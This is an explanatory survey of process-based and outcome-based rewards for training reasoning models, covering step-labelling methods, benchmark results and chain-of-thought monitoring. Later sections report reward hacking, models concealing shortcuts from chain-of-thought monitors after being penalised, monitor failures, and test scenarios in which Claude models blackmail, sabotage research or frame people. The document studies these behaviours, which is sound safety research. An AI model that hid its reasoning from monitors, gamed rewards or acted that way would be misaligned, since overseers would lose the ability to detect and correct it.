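The simplest way to get step labels from final answers is to give every step the same label as the answer. *FreePRM* (2025) does this, and adds a third option besides "correct" and "incorrect" that the reward model can use for doubtful steps.

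Yuan and colleagues use a less obvious method, called *implicit process rewards*. They start with two copies of a language model, each of which can assign a probability to any text. They keep one copy fixed as a reference and train the other so that the following score is high for solutions with right answers and low for the rest:

solution score = β × log(probability under the trained copy ÷ probability under the reference)

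Here β is a constant, which they set to 0.05. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the solution score splits into one score per step. If the trained copy assigns a step twice the probability that the reference does, the step scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If it assigns half the probability, the step scores about −0.035.

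This method needs no step labels or continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting labels by sampling continuations takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They prove that the running total of step scores lies between a soft and a hard estimate of the finished solution's score. But that score comes from the trained copy itself and can be wrong. The proof also doesn't show that a low score will fall on the step that caused the failure, because training uses only the total.

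In later tests on ProcessBench, the method reached an average F1 of 41.5, even with 197,000 labelled solutions. The testers' own rival method, which also used only outcome labels, did much better.

### Judges that write out their checks

A language model can explain what it thinks is wrong with a step before scoring it. *GenPRM* trains a judge to do this, and *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times independently, then combines the verdicts into labels. (A later section discusses DeepSeekMath-V2, which adds another model to check whether the reported errors are real.)

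In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train this kind of judge without step labels, using a method called TIPS ("thinking-induced process supervision"). The judge reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step 1 or 0, and labels the final answer correct or incorrect. It receives a reward of 1 if that last label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and no reward for the step marks.

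The judge evaluates each solution several times, and training compares the reward for each judgment with the average. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75, so the judgments with right verdicts get +0.25 and the others get −0.75. Training then makes everything in the judgments with right verdicts more likely, including their written checks and step marks.

This can improve the step marks because finding an error is a good way to tell that an answer is wrong. In one example, a solution gave 0 raised to a very large power as 1, based on the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. Even before training, a small model wrote in its thoughts that the solution had the rule backwards, and marked both that step and the answer as wrong.

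With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised a small model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The model outscored every trained process reward model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which scored about 79 without special training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concluded from its own comparison that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. The TIPS result is strong evidence against that conclusion, at least for judges that write out their checks.

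Writing out its thoughts seems to be essential to the judge's improvement. In a related experiment, a judge that did so gained 13.9 points from the training, while one that gave only the labels gained 0.7. Training the same model to solve mathematics problems left its F1 about where it started, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement.

Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Measured in bits, the information that the written thoughts contain about the steps is at least

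uncertainty about the answer before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the answer that would remain if every step's correctness were known

Suppose the judge starts with no idea whether the answer is right (1 bit of uncertainty), gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and would still have 0.1 bits of uncertainty if it knew which steps were correct. Its thoughts must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about the steps. This minimum can never exceed 1 bit, because the answer is either right or wrong, whereas saying which of ten steps contains the first error, or that none does, can take about 3.5 bits. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some checking of steps, but only the experiments show that the judge can locate errors.

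In Fan and colleagues' experiments, one model quickly got better at judging final answers, but its judgement of steps improved briefly and then got worse. They suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. TIPS also helped less on tasks where an AI uses tools. The model that gained most on these tasks raised its average accuracy in locating the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail such a task by leaving something out, without taking a clearly wrong step. Fan and colleagues warn against treating the step labels as ground truth when the stakes are high.

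### Blaming the weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, get step scores from outcome labels differently. They assume that a solution succeeds only if every step is right. After each step, their reward model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error.

Jia and colleagues tried the obvious way to train it, which is to take the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution and compare that with the answer key. The model soon turned into an outcome reward model. It gave a meaningful estimate only after the last step, when its input included the whole solution.

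They fixed this with a weighted average that gives every step some influence but gives more to those with high error probabilities:

prediction = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each weight wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α)

Suppose the error probabilities after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The weighted average is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. The smaller α is, the more weight the average gives to the steps with the highest error probabilities.

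The method's average F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2 with one underlying model and 37.6 with a smaller one. Both scores were higher than those of the other outcome-based methods in the comparison, but well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. No step labels went into the training, but Jia and colleagues used some to choose α, trying 20 values on one of ProcessBench's four sets, where human experts had located the errors.

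The assumption about weak links fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In ProcessBench's hardest set, about half the solutions with right answers were flawed.

### A judge of process trained on outcomes

Sampled continuations, implicit rewards, TIPS and weakest-link training all get their labels from an answer key. The resulting model scores the reasoning process, but is itself trained only on feedback about outcomes.

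Such a judge can still catch a mistaken step that leads to a correct answer. Striking out digits happens to work on four fractions, including 16/64, but fails on nearly all the others, so a judge trained on many fractions can learn to mark it wrong even on 16/64. The judge also starts with what its underlying language model learned from text. TIPS probably works so well because it draws on that knowledge, which would explain why it needs a model that already reasons well in writing.

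Outcomes don't help in this way when they never expose the mistake, as with the hypothesis in Demski's example that reward comes from the button. Training a judge only on those rewards would not teach it to mark down reasoning aimed at the button. Process feedback was meant to catch this kind of mistake, and to do so the judge needs some information that doesn't come from results.

### Using the scores

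A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so comparing whole solutions usually requires combining the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues use the lowest score instead.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum |
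|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 |

Both methods rank the solution with four fairly good steps above the one with a single bad step. Their rankings can differ when solutions vary in length. Fourteen steps of 0.9 have a product of just under 0.23, so multiplication ranks that solution slightly below the one with the bad step, while the minimum ranks it far above. Lightman and colleagues mention the product's bias against long solutions, but it hardly mattered in their tests, where choosing by product solved 78.2% of the problems and choosing by minimum solved 77.6%.

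In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N solutions and the one with the highest score wins. Another option is to add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Three solutions that reach 12 and score 0.4 each would then beat one that reaches 15 and scores 0.9. A reward model can also guide a search by scoring unfinished solutions, so only the most promising ones continue.

Best-of-N is a common test of reward models, but it can favour a model that is bad at judging reasoning, because a flawed solution with the right answer counts as a success. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to choose among eight solutions, the models ranked in the reverse of their ProcessBench order. The model trained on sampled continuations came first with 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels came last with 64.9%. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer did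 better than either, at 66.2%.

Step scores can also serve as rewards in training. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model after each step instead of once at the end of the solution. This feedback identifies errors sooner, but if every step gets a positive score, a model can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related failure. The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model being trained was thinking about how to proceed, and training on the sum of the scores taught it to write only such steps and never solve the problem. The paper proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onwards. If the scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, summing credits the steps with 3.05, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9. The new rule credits them with 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, so extra steps can't make up for a bad one. In an example from training, this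 rule made every step of a flawed solution less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

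## Do models trained on their steps do better than models trained on final answers?

A model can do better by getting more answers right, reasoning more soundly, or handling problems unlike those in its training. Feedback on steps can improve one of these without improving the others, and few experiments have measured all three.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on school word problems. Their most outcome-based model saw five worked examples, then trained only on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their most process-based model learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

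The two models were about equally accurate, with the outcome-based model getting 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process-based model 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the outcome-based model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the process-based model's. These last two figures are rough because they depend on whether one annotator or both had to object to a step. The first could be from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%.

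In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The outcome-based model worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so training on final answers would reinforce this solution.

The researchers also used reward models, both to choose among a model's solutions and to train it:

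| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions that an outcome reward model liked | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
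| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet it reduced reasoning errors surprisingly well. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

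They warn against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of feedback mostly agree. But an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings. The models could solve some unfamiliar problems, though neither kind of feedback had a clear advantage on these. On pre-algebra questions from a harder collection, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, compared with 92% for the earlier model GPT-3.

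A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, though in a different experiment. They used the two kinds of feedback to train reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. The reward models chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. The process reward model's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over the outcome reward model at about 8%. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

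The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a fairer test by training smaller reward models that all learned from the same solutions. The large process reward model replaced the human labellers. Some small models got a label for each step up to the first mistake, while others got one label for the whole solution. For some of those, the label came from the large model, which passed a solution only if it judged every step correct. For the rest, it came from checking the final answer against the answer key.

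Training on step labels produced better results than training on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than labels based on the answer key, which count flawed solutions as correct if they happen to end in the right answer. Step labels therefore seem to help both by keeping those solutions from counting as successes and by showing the reward model where a solution went wrong.

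The process reward model's advantage carried over to 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, all newer than the model's training data. It chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. On the calculus questions, the outcome reward model scored 68.9%, below the 80.0% from taking the most common answer. These results are evidence that the advantage generalises, but only to other exam questions.

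Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step data explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in accuracy. Uesato's team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while PRM800K covers 75,000. In the small-scale tests, a little process feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback. Lightman's team also concluded that process feedback has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a safer method improved performance instead of reducing it. But they graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

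### Why DeepSeek gave up on scoring steps

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on final answers. For R1-Zero, the first version, fixed rules rather than a learned reward model checked whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons for dropping process reward models early in the project. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a system for retraining the scorer.

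The difficulty of telling whether a step is correct matches the poor results that Zhang and colleagues got from sampled continuations on olympiad problems.

The evidence for "inevitably" is thinner. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a reward model for helpfulness, not one that scored steps. The language model learned to write responses that scored well but got worse at complex reasoning.

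*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has a more direct example. The researchers trained a model to write critiques, with a process reward based on how closely they resembled human critiques. Late in training, the model started repeating the same critique, and its process reward went up while its outcome reward went down. The researchers fixed this by having the scorer check for repeated arguments first. An earlier version of the reward, which measured how many of the human points a critique covered, had led the model to make far too many points.

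DeepSeek's warning about hacking applies to learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model only predicts whether a step is right, whereas a program can sometimes check it. A program that does arithmetic correctly is much harder for a model to fool, although the model can still exploit anything the program doesn't check.

Rewarding only final answers also has a drawback, as the unsound olympiad solutions mentioned earlier show. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models produce such solutions because guessing an answer and then checking that it fits earns the same reward as deriving it, and a higher reward than giving up. The paper leaves the training experiment to others.

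### When final results contain enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, final results contain nearly as much useful information as step labels, which would make DeepSeek's choice easier to defend. They assume that every step has a true reward between 0 and 1 and that a solution's result is the sum of its step rewards. Process feedback gives the learner each reward, and outcome feedback gives only the total.

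The learner can often infer the reward for each step from the totals. Suppose a solution with steps A and B scores 1, and one with steps A and C scores 0. Because no reward is negative, A and C must both be worth 0, so B is worth 1. With more data, the learner looks for the scoring rule whose totals come closest to the observed ones. It then fills in the missing step rewards with that rule and trains as if it had received process feedback.

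The theorem limits how wrong the learned rule can be about a new model's average total:

error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ N)

H is the number of steps in a solution, N is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of steps makes the limit about 2.8 times as large, and bringing it back down takes eight times as many solutions. That is a large increase, but much better than needing twice as many solutions with every extra step.

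C measures *coverage*, or how well the old data represents what the new model will do. Each step in each situation has a ratio, which is how often the new model takes that step divided by how often the old data contains it. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the choices in the old data were random, and the new model always picks the better option. If earlier choices don't affect the later situations, the ratio for the better option is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 at every step, so C is 2. Comparing whole solutions would give 2^10, or 1,024. The paper's main technical achievement is showing that the smaller number is enough.

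This helps less with language models, because a language model's situation is normally everything it has written so far. The situation at step ten therefore includes the nine earlier choices. The new model reaches that exact text and takes the better option 1,024 times as often as the old data did, so C is 1,024 after all. The theorem is still true, but it offers no advantage unless different solutions can pass through the same situation.

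The theorem also requires the true scoring rule to be among the candidates, and it concerns only total reward. If the total is just a mark for the right answer, striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 earns full credit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. It also doesn't cover a learner that has to collect its own data by exploring. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that step feedback can have a fundamental advantage in that setting.

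A second theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compares two ways of turning results into step scores. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success leads to the best model, while scoring it by the chance of success after the step can lead to a worse one. They conclude that if step feedback does better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in current training methods rather than a lack of information in the results.

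### More right answers, worse reasoning

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) reported in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that process rewards had a large advantage in a very small model, with about half a billion parameters. They trained it on school word problems with different mixtures of outcome and process rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far more steps than the reference contained.

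| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid solutions | Difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

In the results, the process-only model's reasoning was less valid and further from the reference length than the outcome-only model's, although the abstract reports the opposite. The process-only model got the most answers right, but it often repeated steps, contradicted itself or digressed before returning to the right calculation. A reward for matching individual calculations does little to train a model to connect them properly.

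The validity scores come from only 45 problems, so 22% is 10 solutions and 40% is 18. Each model had only one training run. A model trained on a mixture of 10% process and 90% outcome reward got 49.3% of the answers right, which is worse than with either reward alone. This odd result suggests caution about the accuracy figures as well.

Small changes to a reward can matter more than whether it judges steps or answers. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) reports results for a somewhat larger model trained on the same kind of problems. With three basic rewards for format and correct answers, the model scored 0.61 out of 1. Adding the best combination of automatically written rewards raised the score to about 0.80, while adding five chosen at random reduced it to 0.05.

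### Checking a chess player's claims

In May 2026, Kim, Wang and colleagues published a stronger comparison in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They call their method *verifiable process supervision*. They used chess because a program can check much of what a player says about a position. First they trained language models to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis considered three moves and stated what each one captured, whether it gave check, how the game might continue and how likely the player was to win. The team could then extract each claim automatically and check it against the rules of chess or the strong chess program Stockfish.

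During reinforcement learning, the total reward was

reward for the format + reward for the chosen move + weighted average of the scores for the claims

A claimed win rate gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, about half marks if it is 5 points off, and none if it is more than 10 points off. During training, the kinds of claim the model is worst at come to count for more, so easy ones such as spotting a check soon count for less.

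The comparison models started from the same imitation training but received rewards only for the format and the move:

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rate | Move matched the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Moves rewarded | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Moves and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
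| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Moves rewarded | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Moves and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding the claims barely changed accuracy but greatly changed the reasoning. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model rewarded only for its moves didn't play the move its own analysis rated highest. Some of the increase in win-rate error is probably due to missing claims, each of which counts as an error of 100 points, because models that weren't rewarded for claims often stopped making them. The models that were rewarded for claims unsurprisingly improved at what the program checked, but they did so on new positions and without getting worse at chess.

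The written analysis also seems to have had more influence on the move in the model whose claims were rewarded. When the researchers altered the win rates in the analysis so that a different move looked best, the final move changed in 94% of positions for that model and in 42% for the model without rewarded claims. A person reading the first model's analysis would therefore learn more about why it chose a move.

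The pattern was the same on school word problems, where a small model got about 76% of the answers right with either kind of reward. Rewarding both correct arithmetic and agreement between the reasoning and the answer raised the share of correct calculations from 66% to 91%, and agreement from 62% to 89%. When the team rewarded only the arithmetic, agreement reached 82%, so people still have to identify everything a program should check.

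The paper's evidence on generalisation is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested both models with looser instructions, including permission to reason in any form. With free-form reasoning, the score of the model with rewarded claims fell from 54.2% to 49.4%, slightly more than the other model's, which fell from 51.8% to 47.7%. The model with rewarded claims still scored higher, but these figures contradict the paper's statement that the change affected it less.

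### A judge that liked careful-sounding prose

Few subjects have a Stockfish. The obvious substitute is a language model, so the team also trained a chess model using GPT-4o-mini as the judge of its reasoning. The judge scored each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other language models then rated the results out of 5:

| Training | Rating by GPT-4o | Rating by Gemini 3 Flash |
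|---|---|---|
| Moves rewarded, without imitation training | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Moves rewarded, plus the judge's scores | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Moves and checked claims rewarded | 3.42 | 3.50 |

The judge's feedback didn't improve the reasoning by these ratings, and may have made it worse. The model often produced informal "thinking-out-loud" text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge treated a self-questioning style as careful reasoning, whether or not the claims about the board were true. Judging added about 25% to the training time. The program's checks added about 3%, because the team had run Stockfish on all the positions beforehand.

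This is a fairly weak test of language-model judges in general. GPT-4o-mini was an old, small model by 2026, and its four criteria did not include factual accuracy. A judge trained to find errors, such as the TIPS models described earlier, might do much better. But the example shows why DeepSeek worried about learned judges, since a model can learn to sound careful much more easily than it can learn to analyse a chess position.

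### Teaching an AI why

Moral decisions are even harder to check with a program. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the tests, the AI had a goal, some tools and a chance to advance the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way 22% of the time.

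The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a temptation much like the one in the test. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it was more likely to explain why. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

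The best results came from examples that looked quite different from the test. In these, a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader, automated check of its behaviour.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on cases like the test can therefore make a good score less informative about behaviour elsewhere.

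Kutasov and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning for these datasets, so this result doesn't show that feedback on a model's thinking works better than feedback on its answers. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation the AI gives the user, which is part of its output. The models learned by imitating good explanations, and nobody checked whether those explanations matched the computation behind the decision.

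The quality of the examples may matter as much as whether they include reasons. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

The team had some success without any demonstrations of the desired behaviour. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

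It is unclear how far these results carry over to real use. In related work on automating this kind of training, Anthropic cautions that its tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that it did not check whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

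## What happens when a model's written reasoning is rewarded or punished?

The gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation becomes a bigger problem when trainers score the writing. Suppose a teacher takes marks off for simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s. One pupil learns to divide top and bottom by 16. Another still strikes out the 6s mentally but writes "divide by 16" to get the marks. Their written work is identical, so the teacher can't tell them apart until the second pupil tries the same trick on 16/65 and gets the wrong answer, 1/5.

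A penalty on a language model's chain of thought can go wrong in the same way, because it depends only on the text. In a made-up example, a model earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests. It can always pass by taking a shortcut its trainers would reject, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. The trainers then add a *monitor*, a person or another model that reads the reasoning, and subtract half a point whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

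| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the penalty, a model that takes the shortcut earns half a point more by leaving it out of its reasoning, whereas before it gained nothing by doing so. Honest work still earns the least. A penalty of 10 points would strongly discourage mentioning the shortcut, but taking it without mentioning it would still earn the most. The penalty can reduce shortcuts if the model is unable to take one without writing about it first, so its effect depends largely on how much the model needs its written reasoning.

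### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. It is *monitorable* if a monitor can use it to detect or predict something about the model's behavior more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict. When Claude added 36 and 59, it said that it had carried the 1. That account was unfaithful, but anyone who read it could have predicted the answer, 95.

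Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. To show that a step is faithful, researchers have to look inside the model and find that its activations represent the step and that this representation helps to cause the answer. They have to test a particular monitor on new cases to show that conduct is monitorable. A better monitor can make the same text more monitorable without making it more faithful.

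In one of their case studies, a monitor failed even though it had all the information it needed. Three open models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's verdict matched the human verdict 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across the three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

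In one of these cases, a program measured a piece of text, reserved enough memory for two copies, and made the copies. DeepSeek-14B wrote that an end-of-text marker hidden in the middle would make the measurement too short, so the copies would overflow the memory. But the copying commands stop at the same marker, so they never copy more than the program measured. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis. When Li and colleagues made the jurors quote code to support each part of a claim, they accepted almost no analyses as correct.

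The task was hard but not hopeless. Two people agreed with each other moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. But once monitors outperform the experts, researchers can no longer use agreement with experts to show that a monitor is right. They would need another test, such as running the attack that an analysis describes.

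In the other case study, the monitor succeeded, but its success revealed little about the reasoning. DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. It switched to an option about trade routes when the researchers added a note that a Stanford professor favoured that option. A monitor correctly sorted 22 such cases by whether the hint had changed the answer. But the monitor had access to the right answers, and a rule based only on the final answer would have done just as well.

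About 73% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues examined here mentioned the expert. A mention doesn't show how the hint affected the computation, and seven attempts to locate the effect inside the model failed. But *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hints changed a model's answer and its reasoning didn't acknowledge them.

### Penalties for undesirable thoughts

Training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can further encourage the model to conceal reward hacking, according to *Learning to Be Monitored*, which cites *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues, 2025). This fits the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model's written summaries passed the monitor while its decisions still depended on nationality.

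Google later found the same problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, adds some important details. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% *more* common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the figures work out roughly like this:

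| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

So someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. The model mentioned only about 10% fewer hacks, so much of the drop in suspicious words may have come from saying less about each hack.

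In a comparable run after Google stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, since reinforcement learning can increase hacking without any such penalty. This was also a small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger runs.

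OpenAI has also graded written reasoning by accident, with less worrying results. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI checked whether this had made the affected models harder to monitor and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. A little accidental grading may therefore do little damage, but nobody has established how much is safe.

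### Thinking without writing

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if nobody grades it. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model learns to produce a chain of thought because it helps with the output. Its usefulness to a human reader is a by-product, so training can weaken that usefulness whenever the model learns to do without it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. The first is the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, which means the model can leave important thinking out of the text. The second, called *controllability*, is the ability to shape what appears in the chain of thought.

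The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text. Researchers measure their prediction errors with *perplexity*:

perplexity = (1 ÷ the product of the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next)^(1/n)

If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. *Pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, directly optimizes for lower perplexity. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

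This is bad for monitoring, because developers can hardly give up better pretraining. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without written reasoning.

The evidence on controllability is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought, and that control fell quickly with more *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and training on text written by other models can both increase control. The March result therefore cannot be assumed to hold for newer models. It also did not hold for every older model. According to Cheng, Google's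 Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability and expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports from its tests that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6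 Sol.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even on tasks the model can't solve without writing out its thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It defined three levels of how necessary the written reasoning was and found monitoring failures at all of them. Hard tasks therefore do less to keep reasoning honest than one might hope. The text has to contain some of the real work, so a monitor should be able to learn something from it. But a model might have to write out a long calculation, for example, without having to write down why it chose that calculation.

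### Should trainers leave the reasoning alone?

A trainer who finds a bad intention in a model's chain of thought can use it as evidence of a problem to fix, such as a faulty test that made a shortcut possible. The trainer can instead penalize the model for what it wrote, which might remove the intention or only the sentence that revealed it. The next chain of thought will show no bad intention in either case, so training against written reasoning makes it less useful as evidence.

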